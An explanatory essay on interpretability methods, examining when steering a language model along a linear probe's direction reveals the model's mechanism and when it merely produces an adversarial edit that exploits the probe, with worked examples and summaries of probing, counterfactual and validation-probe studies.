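# When steering along a probe reveals a model's mechanism and when it only exploits the probe

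## Probes, steering and what an edit is meant to show

To study what happens inside a neural network by steering along a probe, a researcher first trains a small classifier, the probe, to detect a concept from the network's internal numbers, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a statement is true. The researcher then pushes those numbers in the direction the probe has found and watches the output. If the model pans a film it would otherwise have praised, the probe may have found what the model relies on when it judges films. Researchers usually conclude this, and they are sometimes right, but the push can also change the output for reasons that have little to do with how the model ordinarily judges anything. The steering result alone does not show which has happened.

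### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation, written h. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a mid-sized open model, each activation has 3,584 entries. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer adds its output to the vector it received and passes on the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, set out the rule, which in simplified form is

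h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP, a small network, transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. Later layers can use whatever an earlier layer has added to it, or whatever a researcher has added by hand. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tracked this sum in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. At the word "fail" in "You never fail", the activation reads as negative in the first couple of layers and as positive a few layers later, once the network has taken "never" into account.

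Such a reading usually comes from a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight from w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A score w·h + b above zero counts as a yes. Tigges and colleagues filled a film-review template with either favourable words (incredible, enjoyed) or unfavourable ones (horrible, hated) and recorded the activation at the adjective. They then fitted the weights by logistic regression so that favourable reviews scored high and unfavourable ones low. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. When they applied the probe to ordinary web text and selected the tokens with the most extreme scores, its sentiment labels matched GPT-4's 89% of the time.

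A direction can also be found with less computation by taking the mean difference, which is the average activation for the favourable reviews minus the average for the unfavourable ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two methods gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). The choice of examples can change the direction more. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built mean differences for the concept "this prompt announces a test", varying only the wording that framed each task. Two directions from different tasks with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but two from different wordings had a cosine similarity of about 0.37.

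### Three kinds of edit

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues started with an enthusiastic opening to a film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of their sentiment direction in the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. They were wary of pushing activations outside the range the model normally produces, and based their confidence partly on other experiments.

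A bit of algebra matters for everything that follows. If v is the probe's own weight vector w, the new score is

w·(h + αw) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖².

The probe's reading at the edited site increases by α‖w‖² regardless of what the rest of the model does, so this increase is not evidence about the model.

In ablation, a researcher removes a component and checks what the model can no longer do. To remove the direction w, the researcher subtracts from h its projection onto w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction while a model classified real film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone, because the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation mark.

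Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with subject-verb agreement. After "The manager" a model should prefer "is", and after "The managers" it should prefer "are". Researchers save a component's activation from the plural run, substitute it for the same component's activation in the singular run, and measure how far the preference shifts towards "are". They can also patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Tigges and colleagues did this in Pythia-1.4b, an open model, using the direction from their logistic-regression probe. The patch flipped the model's verdict on 86% of template reviews but only 17% of phrases from real reviews. Patching along a random direction flipped none of the template reviews and under 1% of the real phrases.

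### Decodable and used

An accurate probe shows that a concept is decodable, meaning that a simple formula can recover it from the activation. It does not show that the model uses this information. As Barez and colleagues point out, a residual stream can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models that take in images and language and output actions, gives the example of a probe that is meant to find the target object's position but can score well by finding the red mug, if the mug was the only target in its training data.

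Researchers in natural language processing argued over this between 2019 and 2022. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on the random ones; a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real labels was much weaker evidence about the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word's control label never varies, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, so the control task rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles language. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information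 a probe finds. They removed from BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, every direction from which a linear probe could recover a given property, and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common answer gives 59%), yet removing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing coarse parts of speech cut it to 62%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy showed no significant correlation with importance to the model. Barez and colleagues now treat probes as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by intervening. They also warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove that the model doesn't use the information, since it may hold the same information elsewhere. Noël adds that researchers have yet to apply control tasks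 to the mean-difference directions now in wide use.

So researchers intervene, hoping to find a mechanism. Mueller notes that in the literature on causation, the word refers to the causal chain that links a cause to its effect. Judging an edit requires a narrower definition, in which a mechanism is the causal route by which the model gets from the concept to its output on ordinary inputs. Any edit that changes the output does so through some causal chain, so without the restriction to ordinary inputs, every successful edit would reveal a mechanism by definition. Tigges and colleagues traced one such route in GPT-2 small, through nine attention heads. Some of these heads copy sentiment from the prompt's emotionally charged adjective and verb to the later word "movie". Others copy it from the adjective, the verb and "movie" to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "great" or "terrible".

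### Four outcomes of an edit

An edit along a probe's direction can turn out in four ways:

1. The probe's reading and the output both change, and the effect travels by the model's usual route.
2. The reading changes and the output does not.
3. Both change, but by a route the model does not normally use.
4. The output changes because the edit has disturbed the computation in general.

The best evidence that an edit works through the model's usual computation comes from tasks where the next step follows a known rule. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They used mean differences to find a small subspace that carries this bit at the token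 where the model has just written it. They then flipped the bit in the activation and left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from that activation, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for edits in random subspaces of the same dimension. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

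An edit that changes only the probe's reading exploits the probe, because it leaves the concept as the model represents and uses it unchanged. (Adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them, are closely related.) *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly pure case in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers took a probe for truth and split the model's activations into thousands of separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained for that purpose. Some features weighed heavily in the probe but had little influence on whether the model answered "True" or "False". Removing a set of these moved the probe's reading by a relative 0.24 and flipped 6% of the answers. Removing sets of equal size that mattered to both the probe and the model moved the reading by only 0.05 but flipped between 13%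 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many features were removed. Removing random sets flipped only 1%, so the features in the first set still had some effect on the answers. The probe's direction as a whole also affects the model's answers, so the probe includes both kinds of feature.

An edit that works by an unusual route is harder to detect. It may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on ordinary inputs, or it may push so hard that later layers respond in ways they otherwise never would. Shih and colleagues found signs of the second when they steered Llama and Qwen with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads. The Llama vector, for English-to-Spanish translation, was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on prompts with correct examples and on prompts with scrambled ones. The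 Qwen vector, for changing present tense to past, was 77 times as long as the same difference in Qwen. At full length, the vectors produced 82% and 54%, respectively, of the effect of patching in the correct run's activations at every remaining layer. When shortened to the length of the typical difference, they produced under 2%. This evidence for an unusual route is circumstantial, because Shih and colleagues did not establish what the long vectors triggered.

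The crudest explanation for an edit's effect is general disturbance, which is easy to overlook. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to delete everything a linear probe could learn about grammatical dependencies, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. When they removed 738 random directions instead, it fell to 12%, so most of the drop can be explained without reference to grammar. Without this control, the results would have looked like strong evidence that BERT relies on dependency information.

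The finding that "we steered along the probe's direction and the behaviour changed" rules out a change in the probe's reading alone, but it doesn't distinguish between an effect by the usual route, an effect by an unusual one and a general disturbance. Reporting the probe's reading as well adds nothing, since the algebra guarantees that it moves. A high success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. On one version of their state-tracking task, Shih and colleagues produced the intended next state on 80% of test items by editing the bit itself and on 64% by using a function vector. Yet at most 13% of the function vector's energy (its squared length) lay in the subspace that carries the bit. Later layers might conceivably convert one edit into the other, but the success rates don't show whether they do.

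In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over stories about it and subtracted the average across all the emotions. When they used the directions as probes, the model tended to prefer activities whose descriptions gave a stronger "blissful" reading (a correlation of 0.71) and to disfavor those with a stronger "hostile" reading (−0.74). When they steered with the directions, adding "blissful" raised an activity's preference score by 212 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 emotions they tested, the size and sign of the steering effect closely followed the earlier correlation (0.85). Merely disturbing the model probably wouldn't produce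 such an orderly pattern, but steering could still have changed the preferences by an unusual route, because each added vector was half as long as a typical activation and was applied at several layers at once. The experiment shows that these directions can change the model's stated preferences, but it would take a different kind of evidence to show that the preferences depend on them when nobody is steering.

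## The smallest edit that flips a probe is an adversarial example

An edit can flip a classifier's decision for a good reason or a bad one, and researchers studied the difference in loan applications and photographs before steering became common. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a bank whose software rejects a loan applicant. One counterfactual explanation is that the software would have accepted her if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. But the software might also accept her if she claimed to own two more pets than she does. This false claim is an adversarial example because it flips the decision without changing her ability to repay. The same optimisation problem can produce either kind of change, and for a linear probe, the solution is to steer along the probe's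 own weights.

### Deriving the edit

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for an input x' that lies close to the original input x and whose score f(x') is close to a target s. In the form that Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, use, the search minimises

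(f(x') − s)² + λd(x, x').

The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises distance from the original, and λ sets the balance between them. (Wachter and colleagues attach λ to the first term and raise it until x' comes close enough to the target. With λ on the distance, the same procedure means lowering it.)

Suppose the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and d is the squared straight-line distance. Write δ for the edit x' − x, and m for the gap s − f(x) between the target and the current score. The objective becomes

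(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖².

Any part of δ at a right angle to w makes the edit longer without affecting the score, so the best δ is some multiple tw. Substituting this gives (t‖w‖² − m)² + λt²‖w‖², and setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t = m/(λ + ‖w‖²). For any positive λ the edit falls a little short of the target. As λ shrinks towards zero, the edit approaches

δ = (m/‖w‖²)w,

which closes the gap exactly. No shorter edit can do so, because an edit of length ‖δ‖ changes a linear score by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. Pawelczyk and colleagues arrive at the same formula, although their appendix drops a factor of 1/λ and so names a particular nonzero λ at which the edit is supposed to hit the target. The slip does not affect the formula or the comparisons they base on it.

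Steering with v = w and α = m/‖w‖² is the smallest edit that flips the probe. Researchers often use one α for every activation instead of fitting it to the gap at each one, so steering overshoots for some activations and undershoots for others, though the direction is the same. Ablating w is also an instance, since it is the smallest edit that brings w·h to zero.

### The same formula as an attack

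*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes an approximation to the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. For a linear classifier, the smallest change is exactly −(f(x)/‖w‖²)w, which is the edit above with the target s set to zero, the score at the boundary between the two labels. This edit lands on the boundary, so *DeepFool* multiplies it by 1.02 to cross it. For a deep network, it approximates the network by a linear function around the current image, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, the average edit was about 0.2% as long as the image, treating both as vectors of pixel values.

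Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, for a linear score, Wachter's method and DeepFool give the same edit when s = 0. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises c·ℓ(x') + d(x, x'), where the loss ℓ falls to zero once the label has flipped. They prove that, for a linear score, this attack also gives the same edit as Wachter's method when c = m/‖w‖².

They also compare two methods that use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic inputs. Both methods encode the input as a short vector, look for the smallest change to that vector that flips the classifier, and decode the result. One method, C-CHVAE, was designed to produce explanations, and the other, natural adversarial examples, was designed to produce attacks. Their objectives are identical when they use the same generative model and every feature is free to change.

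The proofs hold only approximately for small neural networks, so Pawelczyk and colleagues ran all five methods on data about incomes and criminal defendants and compared which features each method changed most. Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", and their method agreed closely with the two attacks that use no generative model (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings). C-CHVAE agreed with natural adversarial examples at 0.98 and 1.00. Correlations between methods that use a generative model and methods that don't were lower, between 0.63 and 0.74. So which features a method changed most depended much more on whether it used a generative model than on whether it was designed to explain the classifier or to fool it.

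For a linear probe, the smallest edit that flips the prediction is exactly a step along w, so a researcher who steers along w makes the same edit an attacker would choose to fool the probe.

### A worked example

A model with two-entry activations shows what can go wrong. Let h = (s + n, n), where the concept s is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, equally often, and n is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers s exactly.

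Start from a favourable activation with no noise, h = (1, 0). The probe reads 1 and the target is −1, so m = −2. Since ‖w‖² = 2, the smallest edit is

δ = (−2/2)(1, −1) = (−1, 1),

and it lands on (0, 1). The probe now reads 0 − 1 = −1, as intended. But the second entry of an ordinary activation is pure noise, and for it to equal 1 the noise would have to be ten standard deviations from its mean, which happens less than once in 10²³ draws.

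The researcher could instead shift the activation by the difference between the class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). This shift of (−2, 0) moves the activation to (−1, 0), a typical unfavourable activation, and the probe again reads −1. The mean shift is 2 units long, while the smallest edit is only 1.41. The smallest edit is shorter because it splits the change equally between the two entries, even though the second contains no information about the concept. The probe puts weight on the second entry only because subtracting it cancels the noise in the first.

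The effect of the edit depends on how the rest of the model reads h. The table compares three possible readers. The last is a ReLU unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

| | Start (1, 0) | Smallest flip (0, 1) | Mean shift (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's reading | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sign of h₁ | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

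If the model computes h₁ − h₂, as the probe does, the smallest edit flips the output through the model's usual computation, even though the model would never produce the edited activation. So an off-distribution edit can still reveal a real mechanism.

If the model uses the sign of h₁, it gets the concept right on practically every ordinary input. But the smallest edit sets h₁ to zero, which leaves the model's output undecided. The edit moves other favourable activations from (1 + n, n) to (n, 1 + n), so h₁ now has the sign of the noise. Over many activations, steering would flip the output about half the time. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model relies only partly on the concept, when it relies entirely on it.

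The ReLU unit is a hidden pathway that stays off on ordinary inputs unless the noise is more than five standard deviations above its mean, which happens about three times in ten million. The smallest edit turns the unit on, but the mean shift doesn't. If a later layer subtracts ten times the unit's value from the model's favourable score, the smallest edit lowers that score by 5, and the experiment looks like a success. If the model's output depended only on this unit, the concept would affect the output on almost no ordinary inputs, but steering along a perfect probe would still change it.

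The example exaggerates the gap between the two edits. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but the two sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues compared were almost identical, so choosing between those would matter much less.

Which edit is smallest also depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race, and asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, their method proposed grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The exam scores had a far wider range than the grades, so changing the grades added little to the distance. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the proposed averages stayed between 2.6 and 3.5.

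The same correction works in the two-entry example. If we measure each entry's change in units of that entry's standard deviation (about 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second), the smallest flip from (1, 0) lands on (−0.98, 0.02), an ordinary unfavourable activation. This changes only how we measure distance, not the probe or the target. Scaling each entry separately won't always be enough, because the entries of a real activation also vary together.

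### What makes a counterfactual a good explanation

Wachter's objective requires validity, meaning that the edited input gets the target label, and proximity, meaning that it stays close to the original. Adversarial examples meet both requirements. Wachter and colleagues recognised this and added that a counterfactual should come from a "possible world" as well as a nearby one. They suggested that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Most later proposals try to make that idea precise.

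*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a counterfactual's plausibility from its faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like a draw from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y⁺. It is faithful if it looks like a draw from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the model with parameters θ has learned for that class.

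To show why both matter, they trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. Another method returned what looked like an adversarial example. A third, which searched inside a separate generative model, returned a much more convincing 7. The classifier was highly confident in all three. The third image looks convincing in large part because the generative model had learned what sevens look like. The classifier may not have learned this, so the most convincing image isn't necessarily the best explanation of the classifier.

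Altmeyer and colleagues measure a counterfactual's implausibility as its average distance from real examples of the target class. They measure its unfaithfulness as its average distance from examples they generate using the classifier. To generate these, they start from random inputs and repeatedly nudge them, with some added noise, towards a higher score for the target class.

This measurement is poorly suited to a linear probe. The probe's score rises without limit in the direction of w, so the generated examples would keep moving along w forever, with no distribution to converge to. The probe has learned which side of a boundary an activation falls on, but not where activations normally lie.

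How a classifier is trained also affects how plausible the edits are. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while a classifier is learning and penalises the classifier when they differ from real examples of the target class. Counterfactuals for a conventionally trained linear classifier cluster near the decision boundary, while those for a linear classifier trained this way are much more plausible. Across the paper's experiments, implausibility fell by as much as 90%. Training a probe this way would probably make its edits look more natural, but it would not change the language model or what the model does with the concept.

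Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, are wary of valuing plausibility for its own sake. If an image classifier relies on the background instead of the object, a crude picture that exposes this is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. They also point out that an edit can stay on the manifold of realistic inputs and still be an adversarial example, because a classifier's score can have local irregularities there too.

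In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) instead ask that a counterfactual be connected to real data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path joins it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the classifier assigns the target label although no training example supports it. Across five combinations of classifier and dataset, between 29% and 81% of the inputs they examined had unjustified counterfactuals nearby.

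As Laugel and colleagues note, logistic regression has no such pockets. A linear boundary cuts the space into two halves, and the straight line between any two points in the same half stays in that half. Every edit that flips a linear probe is therefore justified, including the one to (0, 1) in the example above. The probe's output is −1 at every point on the line from (0, 1) to the typical activation (−1, 0).

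Running the test on the whole model instead of the probe would help, but it can still miss a hidden pathway. Suppose the model's output turns unfavourable when h₁ is negative or when the ReLU unit is on. The unit switches off halfway along the same line, but h₁ is already negative by then, so the output never changes. The test would therefore pass an edit that began by triggering a unit the model otherwise never uses.

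### When an edit counts as adversarial

Freiesleben disagrees with Wachter's remark that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing by different names. If a classifier labeled every input correctly, one could still find the nearest image of a 9 to a given image of a 3, so counterfactuals would exist, but nobody could fool the classifier, so adversarial examples would not. On Freiesleben's account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original, because otherwise it may include changes that made no difference to the decision, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

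*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald et al., 2024) instead distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples only by how likely the edited input is under the real data distribution. Both must meet the same requirements for closeness and validity, but the edited input is a counterfactual if its likelihood is above a chosen threshold and an adversarial example if it is below.

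The two accounts can disagree about the same edit. If the edit produces a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, Freiesleben would call it adversarial, while Vaeth and colleagues would call it a counterfactual. If it produces meaningless static, Freiesleben would not call it adversarial, because an image with no true label can't be misclassified. Vaeth and colleagues would call it adversarial if it were close enough to the original.

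The activation (0, 1) is adversarial by Vaeth's definition, since ordinary inputs essentially never produce it. Freiesleben's definition requires a true label, which is hard to supply. The formula that generates the data implies that s = −1 at (0, 1), in which case the probe is right. But for a model that uses the sign of h₁, the same activation is neither favourable nor unfavourable. In a real network, nobody has a generating formula, and nobody can look at 3,584 numbers and say what they depict, as they could with a photograph of a turtle. The sensible standard is whether the edit exploits the probe, meaning that it flips the probe's output but leaves the model's own use of the concept unchanged. The edit is always built in the same way as an adversarial attack, but whether it meets this standard depends on the model.

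### Searching one function to explain another

The comparison with counterfactual explanations fails here because steering along a probe involves two functions, the probe p(h) = w·h + b and the output g(h) that the rest of the model computes from the same activation. The researcher searches for an edit using p but draws a conclusion about g. In a counterfactual explanation, the search and the conclusion both concern the same function, f.

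When the search uses the same model that is being explained, even an adversarial example is informative. If claiming two extra pets gets the applicant her loan, the bank's software does respond to the number of pets claimed. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues describe this in terms of fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches the model's predictions. A valid counterfactual has full fidelity by construction because the search uses the model's own predictions. An edit found by searching a probe has full fidelity to the probe, but this doesn't guarantee fidelity to the model being explained.

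The smallest edit that flips the probe can differ from the smallest edit that flips the model's output. If the model uses the sign of h₁, the smallest edit that changes its output from (1, 0) reduces h₁ by slightly more than 1 and leaves h₂ unchanged. The edit that takes the probe from 1 to −1 is about 40% longer. It changes each entry by 1, although the model doesn't use h₂, and leaves h₁ exactly at the model's threshold. Tiwari and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features that shifted a truth probe far more than they affected the model's answers, which suggests that something similar happens in real networks.

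Researchers who steer also measure g, which supplies part of what is missing. A close parallel in the explanation literature is the surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the one under study. Freiesleben accepts surrogates for attacks, since an adversarial example built on one model often works on another trained for the same task. He is more doubtful about using them for explanations, which have to be faithful to the particular model.

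Bender and colleagues use a surrogate, a smoother copy of an image classifier trained to imitate the original. They follow the copy's gradients to find an edit and stop only when the original classifier's decision has flipped. This is defensible because the copy learned from the original's outputs and the edit is checked against the original. A researcher steering along a probe can also check that the model's output changed. But the probe is trained on labels for the concept rather than the model's outputs, and nothing in its training makes it use the activation as later layers do. In the worked example, the probe is perfectly accurate, but half of its edit goes into an entry that a model that depends only on the sign of h₁ does not use.

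Searching g directly, without the probe, would bring back the original difficulty. If the model contains the ReLU unit, the smallest edit might push h₂ past 0.5 and switch the unit on. The result would be true of the model but a poor guide to what it does on ordinary inputs.

One response is to check the edit with classifiers that played no part in the search. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) alter an image generator's internal code until a classifier, such as a smile detector, changes its classification. They then apply separately trained predictors for other attributes, such as glasses or lipstick, to the images before and after the edit. The change in each prediction indicates what else the edit altered. They caution that this measure is reliable only if the predictors generalise well. To save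 computation, they suggest fitting the predictors as linear models on the generator's internal code. The search runs in the same space, so the predictors may share some of the weaknesses that it exploits.

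## Testing an edit with probes it was not built on

For a linear probe, a formula gives the smallest edit that reaches a target reading. A non-linear probe has no such formula, because the direction in which its reading changes fastest varies from one activation to the next. Researchers therefore search for an edit by gradient descent. They keep the probe's weights fixed and repeatedly adjust the activation in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the gap between the probe's reading and the target. Attacks on image classifiers use the same kind of search, and it can find any weakness the probe has. One safeguard is to read the edited activation with other probes that were not used in the search.

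Some concepts need the search only because of how researchers label them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT model trained on moves from the board game Othello. A non-linear probe could read the board from the model's activations but a linear one did poorly, so the researchers edited the board by gradient descent on the non-linear probe. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), researchers labelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. With these labels, linear probes worked and adding a single vector was enough to edit the board.

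### Editing how BERT parses a sentence

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used gradient descent to change the grammatical structure that a probe reads from BERT. They updated the activations at one layer until the probe's error had not improved for 5,000 consecutive steps, then ran the remaining layers on the result.

They did this with four kinds of probe, each trained on 5,000 parsed sentences. A depth probe predicts how far each word lies below the root of the parse tree, the diagram of a sentence's structure. A distance probe predicts how many links separate two words in the tree. Both are linear transformations of the activation. The other two predict the same distances with small networks of two and three layers.

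The test sentences were all ambiguous. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the gap can take an adverb such as "immediately" or a subject such as "she". If BERT uses the structure that the probe reads, then editing the activations towards one parse should make the words that fit that parse more likely. Tucker and colleagues argued that this distinguishes their edits from adversarial examples, since both target parses are correct. But the search could still reach the target parse through an activation that BERT would never compute.

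In a BERT trained to fill in missing words, edits with the three-layer distance probe shifted predictions toward words that fit the chosen parse. Editing any of layers 6 to 14 toward the plural parse made plural verbs significantly more likely, and at layers 4 to 21 plural verbs were more likely after edits toward the plural parse than after edits toward the singular parse. In the second kind of sentence, edits toward the adverb parse raised the probability of adverbs at layers 4 to 13, and the two parses had significantly different effects at layers 5 to 19. A general disturbance would not shift predictions toward whichever parse was chosen. Edits with the depth probe, however, produced no consistent change.

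They then tested a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" The probes were accurate on this model too, but editing with them had no consistent effect for any of the four. The effect depended more on the layer edited than on the target parse. They suggested, without claiming proof, that this model does not use the syntax that the probes detect. To support this, they drew the parse trees implied by the edited activations, which had the intended structure. This is weak support if the trees came from the probe that guided the search, because the search continues until that probe gives the intended reading.

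Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) overturned this conclusion in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*. They point out that a model may store the same information twice. If the probe learns to read one copy and the later layers use the other, the search edits only the probe's copy and the output stays the same. To see whether BERT stores syntax redundantly, they split its 768-entry activations in half and estimated how much information each half carries about word depth. In the question-answering model, the halves carried 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information) and the whole activation carried 2.8, so either half held nearly all of this information.

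To remedy this, they trained the probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the activation at each step, so that the probe had to learn from every copy. With 40% of the entries hidden, edits changed the question-answering model's answers much more, and in the direction the parse required. Depth probes now also worked on the word-filling model. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so better parsing does not explain the improvement. Part of the earlier null result seems to have come from undertrained probes, because an ordinary distance probe had a small effect after 100 passes through the training data and a smaller one after 30. In two other models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, edits still shifted the predicted probabilities by no more than 1%.

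In one of the 2022 experiments, an edit also improved a model. The question-answering model had to answer "What was green?" about "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", where only the verb shows that the cabinet was green and not the keys. Editing layer 4 towards the correct parse raised the model's score, which merely disturbing the activations would be unlikely to do. But when the researchers used the highest dropout rates and drove the probe's error to its lowest levels, the model did worse. They suspected that the activations had become unlike any the model normally produces.

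Where a model stores two copies of the parse, a second probe might have exposed the problem. If it read the copy that the search had not changed, it would still have decoded the old parse.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Researchers who study counterfactual images already use a check of this kind. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) proposed an oracle score and a label variation score. The oracle score is the share of edited images on which a second classifier agrees with the one under study. The label variation score measures how much an edit changes the predictions of classifiers for other attributes, much as Goldwasser and Hooker's check does.

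Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed similar measures for activations. They train validation probes on sentences that were not used to build the edit, and measure three things.

*Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the target concept. It equals 1 − δ(P, P\*), where P is the validation probe's prediction after the edit and P\* is the prediction a perfect edit would produce. δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the edit is meant to make a subject plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to "plural" after the edit.

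*Selectivity* measures how little the edit changed another concept. It equals 1 − δ(after, before)/m, where m is the largest change possible from the starting prediction. If a probe for the other concept gave 90% to one of two values before the edit and 60% afterwards, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.67.

*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), so it is low if either is low. Leaving the activation unchanged gives perfect selectivity, but reliability is near zero if the probe gave the old value a high probability.

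Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT's choice of verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other concept was the grammatical number of the distracting noun, "keys". In the last layer, validation probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the distracting noun's number with 88.4%.

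Two of the methods erase a concept. INLP, which Elazar and colleagues used in their removal experiments on BERT, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes its direction. RLACE finds a small subspace to remove by training an eraser against a classifier. The other four methods set the concept to a new value. AlterRep, which *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) introduced, starts from INLP's classifiers but moves the activation to the desired side of each one and leaves the rest of it unchanged. The remaining three are attacks from image classification, which Canby and colleagues used against a non-linear probe. FGSM moves every entry of the activation up or down by ε, whichever reduces the probe's error. PGD takes many smaller steps and keeps every entry within ε of its starting value. AutoAttack combines several attacks.

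The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer, at the strength where its reliability was highest.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | sets a value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | sets a value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | sets a value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | sets a value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
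| RLACE | erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
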